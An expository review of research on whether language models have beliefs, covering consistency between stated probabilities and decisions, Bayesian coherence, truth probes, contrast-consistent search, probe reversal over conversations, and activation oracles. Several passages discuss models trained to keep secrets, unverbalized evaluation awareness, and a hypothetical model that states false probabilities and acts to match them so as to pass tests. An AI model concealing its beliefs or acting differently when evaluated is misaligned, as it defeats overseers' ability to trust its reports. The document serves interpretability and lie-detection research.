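A doctor who thinks there is a 25% chance that a patient has kidney disease will give that figure when asked. She will also order a test if the rule is to test anyone above 20%, and refuse a bet on the disease that is favourable only above 33%. Her 25% explains all three responses, and if a model has a degree of belief about the patient, one number should likewise predict its reports, bets and decisions. An evaluator can check this without knowing whether the patient has the disease.

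### One number for sixteen outputs

Smolin and Wilder ran this test on nine models, from the small open model Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first domain, medicine, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, whose players have hidden roles, and the unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and had to predict which of two groups would have the higher average result.

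Each case called for sixteen outputs. Three expressed a probability: a number between 0 and 1, a choice among five numerical ranges, and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen were decisions. One was a direct choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve formed four sets of three, and each set presented the same choice as a probability threshold, a bet and a pair of costs.

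In one set, the threshold version tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. The bet gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth

4p − (1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above 20%. In the third version, missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one. Not screening then costs 4p on average and screening costs 1 − p, so screening is better above 20% here too. In general, a gain of r against a loss of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

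They then assumed that each case has a single latent belief, z, between 0 and 1, and that all sixteen outputs depend on the case only through z. For decision j, the formula is

logit Pr(act) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. The constants α_j and β_j are the same for every case in a domain. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) equals −α_j/β_j, so these constants show the threshold it really uses, and a larger β_j means that it switches more sharply there. Suppose the threshold is 20% and β_j is 4. A model with z at 25% would screen the patient 76% of the time, and one with z at 15% would do so 20% of the time. The probabilities that the model states are assumed to scatter around z.

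The requirement that β_j be positive matters because a single number with enough decimal places could encode any sixteen outputs. Under the formula, a higher z always makes the model more likely to act, as a higher degree of belief should.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on some cases and tested the formula on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability outputs and predicted the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the concordance of these predictions was between 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, and it extends AUROC to outputs with more than two values. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the outputs. Less capable models scored much lower. Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the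 predictions.

When Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three domains and two of the three versions, it also accurately predicted the strongest models' choices in the remaining domain and version. Someone who had seen one of these models apply thresholds and costs to decisions about patients and experiments could therefore predict its bets about werewolves.

### How good a measurement one stated probability is

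For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other available outputs combined, where predictive power is measured as concordance above the 0.5 expected from guessing. This matters because an evaluator would rather ask one question than sixteen. It also supports verbalised confidence better than a calibration record does, because it links the stated probability to the model's later choices. For weak models, the stated probability summarised the other outputs much less well.

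A high concordance doesn't show that z is a probability, though. If a model screened patients above 20% in one version of a decision and above 40% in an equivalent version, z could still rank every pair of patients correctly in both. The thresholds are better evidence of whether z is a probability. GPT-5.6 Terra's were close to the instructed ones in all three versions. Weaker models' thresholds differed more from the instructed ones and depended on the wording. These models also often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act in an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief that are not held directly as probabilities.

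A model's stated probability can also change while it is reasoning. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a probability. They then sampled five stated probabilities after each passage. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the passages. For instance, if one passage focused on a patient's age and another on his normal blood pressure, the probabilities might cluster around 40% after the first and 20% after the second.

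Reports and decisions usually predicted each other better when they followed the same passage than when they followed different ones. But a different passage about the same case still helped, so the belief depends partly on the model's weights and partly on the particular instance. Each of the sixteen prompts in the main experiment also asked for reasoning first, so chance differences in reasoning may partly explain why the predictions there were imperfect.

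### Probabilities that don't add up

Smolin and Wilder's cases each have one unknown, so their test can't show whether a model's probabilities for related events fit together. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, which are now several generations old. They used 24 pairs of events, such as a day in England being rainy and being cold. For any two events A and B,

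P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0,

because a day that is rainy or cold is either rainy, or cold without being rainy. The models' answers broke this rule and others like it. Larger models broke them by less, but none was perfectly coherent.

The errors had the same pattern as people's. They were small for rules that add as many probabilities as they subtract, and larger for rules that add more than they subtract. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the model has coherent underlying probabilities but that each report is shifted towards the middle of the scale. Suppose every report equals 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 10 percentage points. Underlying values of 50%, 20% and 70% satisfy the rule above, but the model would report 50%, 26% and 66%, an error of 10 points. In a rule with two added and two subtracted terms, these shifts would cancel.

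Incoherent reports therefore don't rule out a coherent degree of belief, but they are also poor evidence for one, because a system that answered 50% to every question would produce a similar pattern of errors.

Incoherence can also cost money. If a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, it should be willing to pay $1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1, and so lose 10 cents either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of real events, asking about related events either in separate chats or in the same one. Coherence is easier to achieve within a single chat, because the model can read its earlier answers and adjust the next one to fit.

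Bayes' rule also governs how probabilities should change with evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models follow the rule more closely. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation.

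In an invented example, a model gives a patient a 20% chance of kidney disease before a test, and states that the test is positive in 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, a positive result should raise its estimate to 43%, but it answers 60%, so its four figures are inconsistent. But if the test is really positive in only 15% of healthy people, 60% is exactly right, and the mistake was in the model's stated false-positive rate. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that the models' explicit probabilistic pictures of the world are inaccurate.

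Much of the incoherence may come from models answering without reasoning first. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they didn't reason, but reasoning and the ability to run code greatly improved their updates.

### Actions that contradict stated confidence

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their actions in a separate prompt. In one experiment the models bet on forecasting questions from Metaculus. A model that gives an event 80% when the market gives it 60% should bet that it will happen. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet against their own confidence more often than with it. Most of the seven had bet correctly on a fair coin, so the mechanics of betting were not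 the main difficulty.

In a second experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. In a third, a user told them that their answer was wrong. The models showed a moderate tendency to search more and back down more readily when their confidence was low, but some models' tool use was unrelated to their confidence. Calibration only weakly predicted consistency, with an average correlation of 0.17. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) also treats the two as separate properties, since a model can act in line with its stated confidence and still be badly miscalibrated.

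Part of the mismatch in the betting experiment could be reasonable. The market's odds are evidence, and a model that gave 80% on its own might move to the market's 60% after seeing them, so that neither side would be worth backing. But this would make its bets arbitrary rather than wrong most of the time, and it has no bearing on the search experiment. Pal and colleagues suggest that the usual methods may fail to measure the confidence that models act on, or that models may have no fixed confidence to measure. They think both explanations are probably partly true.

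Other studies of this question have reached conflicting results. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models often state their uncertainty accurately but act as if errors carried almost no penalty, even when the penalty is severe. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but that those estimates were too high.

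When a model answers despite a heavy penalty, it may be quite unsure of its answer but give the penalty less weight than the instructions require, in which case the fault is not in its beliefs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models tend to use their own preferences instead of those a user specifies.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) designed two tests that require no assumptions about what a model prefers. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

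The first test checks whether the model's stated probability reflects all the information its decisions draw on. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 40 and rules it out in 60. If 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 are ill, the rate is 30% in both groups and the decisions add no information. If 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 60 are ill, the decisions reflect information missing from the 30% estimate. The second test checks whether the model's choices shift steadily in one direction as its stated probability rises.

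All sixteen combinations of model and medical dataset failed the first test, but the strongest models failed by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Only one of the sixteen clearly failed the second test.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the same models' probabilities were coherent. If half of a group of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 40% chance of disease and non-smokers 20%, it should give a patient from that group 30% when it isn't told whether the patient smokes. The models often broke this rule, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't always do well on this one.

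### Whether these findings conflict

Most of these experiments test different things. If a model pulled every stated probability towards 50% in the way Zhu and Griffiths describe, its figures for related events would be inconsistent with each other, and it would fail the coherence tests. But each figure would still rise and fall with the underlying probability, so an evaluator could use it to predict the model's decisions, and the model would do well on Smolin and Wilder's tests.

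Noise may partly explain the failures that Yamin and colleagues found. A model's stated probability varies with the reasoning that happens to precede it, so a decision reached through separate reasoning would add information even if both came from one degree of belief, just as a second reading from an unsteady thermometer does. When Smolin and Wilder inferred z from all sixteen outputs, which averages out much of this noise, the decisions of capable models contained little further information about the true outcome.

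Pal and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's, because both compare stated probabilities with bets. The studies used different models and procedures. GPT-5.6 Terra is much more capable than GPT-4o. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every answer, while Pal and colleagues took some of their confidence figures from the probabilities of a one-letter reply. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models also acted inconsistently, which suggests that capability explains part of the difference. Repeating the Metaculus experiment with the strongest current models would show how much of the difference it explains.

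### How much evidence stands behind a belief

Even if one number predicts everything a model would do now, it doesn't show how easily the model would change its mind. Suppose someone starts with no idea how a coin is weighted. After seeing k heads in n tosses, a Bayesian who treats every possible weighting as equally likely at the start gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

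One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads. But if the next sixteen tosses include twelve heads, the estimate based on two tosses rises to 70%, while the one based on forty rises only to 57%. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the current prediction the *content* of a belief, and they use *weight* for the number of new observations the belief counts for. For a Bayesian, the weight is the number of tosses already seen, here two or forty.

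To measure a model's weight, they gave it evidence about a coin, added m new tosses, and estimated how strongly its new answer depended on the old proportion of heads (a slope, a) and on the new proportion (a slope, S). The weight is

w = m × a/S.

With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a Bayesian's slopes are 64/82 and 16/82, so w is 64.

Each model received the old evidence either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary, such as "35 heads and 29 tails". A Bayesian would treat the two identically. The table gives the weight of 64 tosses in four of the nine open models, which answered without reasoning. The two questions were how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses and what the probability of heads was on the next toss.

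| Model | Next 100 tosses, record | Next 100 tosses, summary | Next toss, record | Next toss, summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The weight depends on the form of the evidence and the question. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In another comparison, Li and colleagues selected records and summaries that had led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In five of six models, the two estimates moved by clearly different amounts.

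Li and colleagues propose that the models do not keep a count of their evidence but work out each answer anew from the text. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the counts and gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses appeared as a record or a summary. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

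The researchers also edited activations so that a model would answer as if it had seen a different proportion of heads. In two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new tosses removed most of the change, but a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. A belief based on real tosses survived the new evidence much better. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the edited answer lasted about as well as one based on real tosses. So making a model give the same answer as it would after real tosses doesn't guarantee that it has the same belief.

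Based on these results, Li and colleagues separate three notions of an internal state. The *report* notion identifies the state by what the model reports about it. The *functional* notion identifies it by what the model does next and how it revises. The *access* notion depends on whether the model can predict its own revisions better than an observer who sees only the text, which they leave open.

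The first two notions differ in the smaller models. Telling Llama 3.1 8B the coin's probability of heads changed its stated estimate but had almost no effect on the probability it gave to heads when continuing a sequence of tosses. Showing it 64 tosses changed that second probability but had almost no effect on the stated estimate. Li and colleagues conclude that these models have at best one degree of belief for each way of asking, whereas Smolin and Wilder found a single one in strong models. The two notions differ less in larger models.

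### The sceptic's reply

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A hospital's printed risk chart might assign points for age, blood pressure and diabetes, and list a probability, a screening decision and a fair bet for each total. The total would perfectly predict all three outputs, yet nobody thinks the chart believes anything about the patient.

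The chart covers only one disease and a fixed list of questions, whereas the strongest models' choices remained predictable in new domains and under new wordings. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief best explains what the system does, so they would consider this breadth a large part of having beliefs. Representationalists would still ask whether some state inside the model represents the patient as probably ill and produces the answers.

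Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both of their tests, its outputs on the cases tested are indistinguishable from those of a nearly rational agent that really holds the stated belief. They describe passing as closer to failing to refute the belief than to proving it. A sophisticated model that stated false probabilities and made all its test decisions to match them would also pass.

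Some researchers avoid the dispute by defining their terms narrowly. *BASIL* (2025), which studies how models revise their probabilities under social pressure, uses "belief" only for the probabilities a model gives when asked, and doesn't assume they correspond to anything inside the model. This definition is enough for deciding whether to rely on a model's advice, but not for deciding whether the model is lying.

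The sceptic can also point to the written reasoning in Smolin and Wilder's experiment. A model might write that the patient's risk is about 25%, compare this with the threshold of 20%, and recommend screening. The model need not have had the figure that explains its decision before it began to write. It would still have to reach similar figures for the same patient in sixteen separate passages. It might do so because one lasting state guides them all, or because it makes much the same calculation from the same profile each time, and its outputs would look alike in either case.

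## Experiments that read beliefs from a model's activations

If a lasting state guides a model's answers, researchers should be able to find it in the activations. Most researchers have looked for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, which is simpler than a degree of belief.

### How to build a truth probe

Researchers usually start with statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run each statement through the model and record the activation at one layer for the final word. They use the final word because these models process text from left to right, so the activation at "earth" in "The earth is round" can't reflect the word "round".

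The probe is often a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ·h + b)).

Here θ is the list of weights and b is a constant. We can picture θ as a direction, because the further an activation lies along it, the higher the probability. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only θ and b, to reduce the average of

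−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the label is "true" and 0 if it is "false". For a statement labelled true, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30.

A probe trained on statements about cities might classify other statements about cities correctly by picking up something peculiar to that topic, so researchers also test probes on new topics. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this in 2023 with Meta's OPT 6.7B. They collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, trained small neural networks as probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with the larger LLaMA 30B and added a set of statements about capitals. Their probes classified between 69% and 97% of the statements on the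 new topic correctly, although the top score, for capitals, partly reflects an overlap with the statements about cities.

### What happens when a sentence contains "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. The ranges cover probes at three layers.

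| Test statements | What the probe trained on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific facts | Other topics | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other topics, without added negations | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | Every topic, plus negated statements about companies | 53–60% |
| Companies | Other topics | 72–77% |
| Negated companies | Other topics, without added negations | 43–56% |
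| Negated companies | Every topic, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

The probes that scored below 50% did worse than chance, so they were probably detecting something that goes with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. A probe that ignored "not" altogether would do even worse, because it would judge each negated sentence the same as the original and be right about only 18% of the negated facts.

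In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest that a model could represent both whether a statement is true and whether the things it mentions are closely associated, as Beijing and China are. Both values are high for "Beijing is in China", but only the association is high for "Beijing is not in China". A probe trained on sentences without negation can rely on either. Training on sentences together with their negations should help, because association then gives the wrong answer half the time.

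Marks and Tegmark tested Llama 2 models on deliberately simple statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model's activations, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", so a probe for one would have misread the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark conclude that models develop a more general representation of truth as they get larger. They also checked that the separation did not just reflect how probable the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Across such negated sentences, truth and probability were negatively correlated (−0.63).

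They recommend a simpler probe, whose direction runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. Logistic regression instead finds the direction that best separates the labels, which may tilt away from the truth direction to avoid interference from another feature. The simpler probe was about as accurate as logistic regression, and editing activations along its direction changed the model's outputs more.

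### A probe that needs no labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would work even where people don't know the answers. Their contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses only the fact that a yes-or-no question can't have both answers. The researcher writes out each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records an activation for each. A probe turns these into p⁺, the probability that the "yes" version is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "no" version is. Training minimises the average over all questions of

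[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 to everything. The second term, the confidence loss, is 0.25 for that answer and is small only when at least one of the probabilities is near zero. A probe that output zero for every sentence would have a confidence loss of zero, but its consistency loss would be 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a total loss of only 0.0001.

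A probe could also do this by detecting which version ends in "Yes". To prevent that, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This is meant to leave truth as the main difference between the two versions.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71% of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one option, were right 67% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 84%. Probes trained on one kind of question often worked on others. In a further test, the researchers put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80% to 71%, while CCS stayed above 80%. Questions with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than the wrong answers. The test therefore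 doesn't clearly show that the model outputs falsehoods while its activations register the truth.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on plain sentences and their negations, the loss was very low but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave the plain sentences an average probability of 0.97 and the negated ones 0.04, though about half of each were true. It was detecting the word "not", even though the subtraction was meant to remove that difference. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that even without the grammatical difference, the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

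Many properties are as consistent as truth, a deeper problem that better subtraction would not solve. For example, if a claim has a 60% probability of being true and widely believed, it has a 40% probability of being false or not widely believed, and the two add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann add that the confidence loss makes CCS useless for measuring credences. If a model had a credence of 0.6 in a claim, a probe that output 0.6 for the claim and 0.4 for its negation would have a loss of 0.16, so training pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 whatever the model's credence is.

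### The evaluator's information inside the probe

A supervised probe learns to classify a model's activations from labels that researchers supply, and those labels can be wrong. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's dataset labels the statement that humans have five senses as true, although people have more. If many labels were wrong in this way, a probe that detected what textbooks claim would score higher than one that detected truth. Researchers can reduce the problem by using only undisputed claims, but they want to apply the probe to claims whose truth they don't know, where they can't check which property it detects.

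Even if every training label is correct, a probe's output may not be what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. By reversing his tips, that person can forecast prices well from the tips alone, but the forecasts are the opposite of what the uncle believes. A probe may likewise match its labels by reversing what the activations encode.

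Lie detectors need even more outside information. In a test set described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer on a statement that it otherwise gets right. Applying that label requires the instructions, the true answer and the model's other outputs. CCS needs less, but its loss stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped throughout, so someone still has to decide which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to decide this when they measured accuracy, and proposed a way to decide it without them.

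### Facts that change sides during a conversation

Most truth probes are trained and tested on isolated sentences. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks a probe's readings through whole conversations, mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers added a yes-or-no question to the conversation, supplied each answer in turn, and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They had trained the probe, a logistic regression, on basic science and on simple questions about the model, such as whether it is a language model.

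In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and included two examples of reversed answers. The probe's readings reversed too, so it now read false answers as factual. The probe had apparently been detecting the answer the model was supposed to give. To correct this, they trained a new probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, with answers labeled by whether they were actually true in both cases.

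They summarised its readings with a margin score:

margin = the sum over questions of φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻).

Here a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the other answer, and φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability, θ·h + b. If the factual answer scores +3 and the other −2, the question adds 5. If the scores later change to −1 and +3, it subtracts 4. A negative margin therefore means the probe ranks the other answers above the factual ones.

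One conversation was about whether the model is conscious. In another, the model began by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. In both conversations, margins for general facts stayed roughly the same, but margins for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | On opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
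| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| What the model is | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The answer key counts the model's denial of conscious experience as factual. Some philosophers would dispute that, but the readings reversed regardless of which answer is right. The researchers pasted in both conversations from scripts Gemma had not written, though a conversation about consciousness that Gemma did take part in had much the same effect. The 12-billion-parameter version showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

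CCS was less robust. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of general facts correctly without a conversation. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on general facts.

### Whether the belief changed

One could take the result at face value and say that the model changed its mind about chakras. Its answers changed along with its activations, and it kept its view of general science, as a person would after being persuaded on one subject. If each instance is a separate believer, it isn't odd for a belief to exist in one conversation and not in another.

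But the readings changed far too easily for this to explain everything. In one script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. A person who argues both sides of a case doesn't usually change their mind at every turn. The readings about chakras also moved part of the way back after a single added exchange in which the user asked for a review of the conversation and the model criticised its earlier replies. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely affected the readings, although the model had supposedly just written it. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adopting a role that the conversation suggested.

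That would explain the readings but wouldn't settle what the model believed while it played the role. An instance playing the tour guide who always promises sunshine may still represent rain as likely. To support a similar account here, researchers would have to find a second state that kept marking the chakra claims as false and that affected the output. Lampinen and colleagues saw the same reversal across the model's later layers, but they used probes trained on the same questions, which might not detect such a state.

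Another possibility is that the probe measured the opinions of whichever character the text portrayed, rather than the model's own beliefs. On questions of basic science, what is true and what the speaker sincerely thinks are nearly always the same. Adding opposite day to the training does not separate them, because someone playing that game still holds the ordinary opinions and merely says the reverse. They differ only when the speaker is a character with odd opinions, which is when the readings flipped. On this interpretation, the probe worked correctly throughout, and it would be a poor lie detector but possibly a good guide to what the model will say next.

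### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

All three interpretations leave open whether the state the probe reads has any influence. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property, each with its own test.

*Information* means that the activations reveal something about the property. If Z is the property and h the activation, a probe with an average loss of L on new examples shows that

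I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

When half the statements are true, the entropy of the truth labels, H(Z), is one bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.4 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.6 bits of information about truth. Every successful truth probe likewise shows that the activations carry some information about truth.

*Use* means that the model relies on the information to do its task. To test this, a researcher edits the activation so that probes become less certain about the property (Harding calls this an "ablate" intervention) and checks whether the output gets worse. The edit has to work against every plausible probe, because nobody knows how the model's later layers read the information. It must also leave the readings of probes for other properties nearly unchanged, because a change to one of those properties might otherwise have made the output worse. The output also has to get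 worse in the expected way. Suppose a model that continues "The man with the children" gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If it used information about number, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. A switch to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" would show only that the edit had disturbed something other than number.

*Misrepresentation* means that the activations can represent the property incorrectly, so a representation can help explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Harding's example is a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, editing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model accept the sentence.

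Marks and Tegmark's experiments give some evidence of use. They gave a model the prompt "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing an activation near the end of the statement moved the model towards "TRUE". But a whole activation may contain other differences between the two sentences, so this fails Harding's requirement to leave everything else unchanged. Steering is more precise because it pushes an activation along one chosen direction. When Marks and Tegmark steered along the truth direction, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

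A belief should affect a model's related predictions as well as its judgments of what is true. If steering makes a model believe that Chicago is in Canada, the model should also predict that shops there take Canadian dollars. Editing the Eiffel Tower's location in a model had this kind of effect, changing what the model wrote about a walk to the tower. Without such effects, the direction used for steering may matter only when someone asks the model whether a statement is true.

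Steering results can also depend on context. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's activations, just before the answer, and steered along it. This made "yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation. They could not run this test on the readings behind the margin scores, their main result, because they had taken those readings after the answer was already in the text. Whether Gemma uses what those readings measure therefore remains untested.

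*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time and so make claims about representation less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation condition, as do Herrmann and Levinstein, who consider it redundant for beliefs. They regard the use condition as the difficult one. If a model loses the information about whether a noun is singular or plural, we know which mistake to expect. It is much less clear what a model should do when it loses the information about what is true, because nobody knows the overall procedure by which a model turns beliefs into text.

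### Asking a second model about the activations

A probe answers one question, and researchers need a new set of labels for each new question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained a copy of a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. The prompt to this "oracle" contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. Early in the oracle's own calculation, a program adds the activation v to the vector h at each placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

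h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The oracle trained on about a million examples. Depending on the example, it had to answer a question about the instructions a model had received, guess the words before or after an activation, or answer a yes-or-no question such as "Is this statement true?"

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. The researchers also trained models on invented facts about fictional people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food, and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only the person's name. For three open models, its accuracy was about 14%, against 5% for an untrained copy. The secret words and invented facts were absent from the prompts, so the oracles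 were extracting something the models had learned.

An evaluator still has to decide whether to trust these answers, since they are themselves outputs of a language model. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrongly and seldom express uncertainty, because nothing in their training taught them to. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also reports vague answers and invented details, and describes a problem called text inversion. From an activation recorded at the end of "The earth is flat", an oracle might reconstruct the sentence and then judge it for itself. It would answer "false" even if the model being examined had never assessed the claim. There is a similar worry that an Othello probe might work out the board from the moves, but the worry is harder to dismiss for an oracle, because it knows as much about the world as the model it examines.

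*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle directly whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. It gives the options in both orders because an oracle may favour whichever comes last. The training tasks that Karvonen and colleagues describe include no answers labelled by what a model believes about its own situation, so the oracle has to apply the ordinary English word "believes" to a vector without having learned from such labels.

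### The argument that internal methods need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods like these are too fragile to show what a model believes unless researchers also study how it behaves in many settings. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A wedding planner who thinks rain unlikely may still plan as if it will rain, because a ruined wedding would be much worse than an unneeded tent. The same person will water the garden that morning, because rain is unlikely. Acceptance varies with the stakes, whereas belief is supposed to respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to the next.

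An accepted claim can guide what a model outputs, fit with other accepted claims and appear across many subjects, so it could satisfy most of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for a belief. A probe trained on plain statements of fact can't distinguish belief from acceptance, because the two coincide in all its examples. Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers could easily build a set of examples in which they differ.

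Friedman and Duede compare the situation with research on weakly electric fish, which locate objects by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists had studied the fish's responses by applying signals across the whole body. They realised that prey produces much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would have missed with the earlier method. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation, and using severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They cite a 2025 study in which debating and reading changed models' stated opinions and their choices, a finding that required no access to activations.

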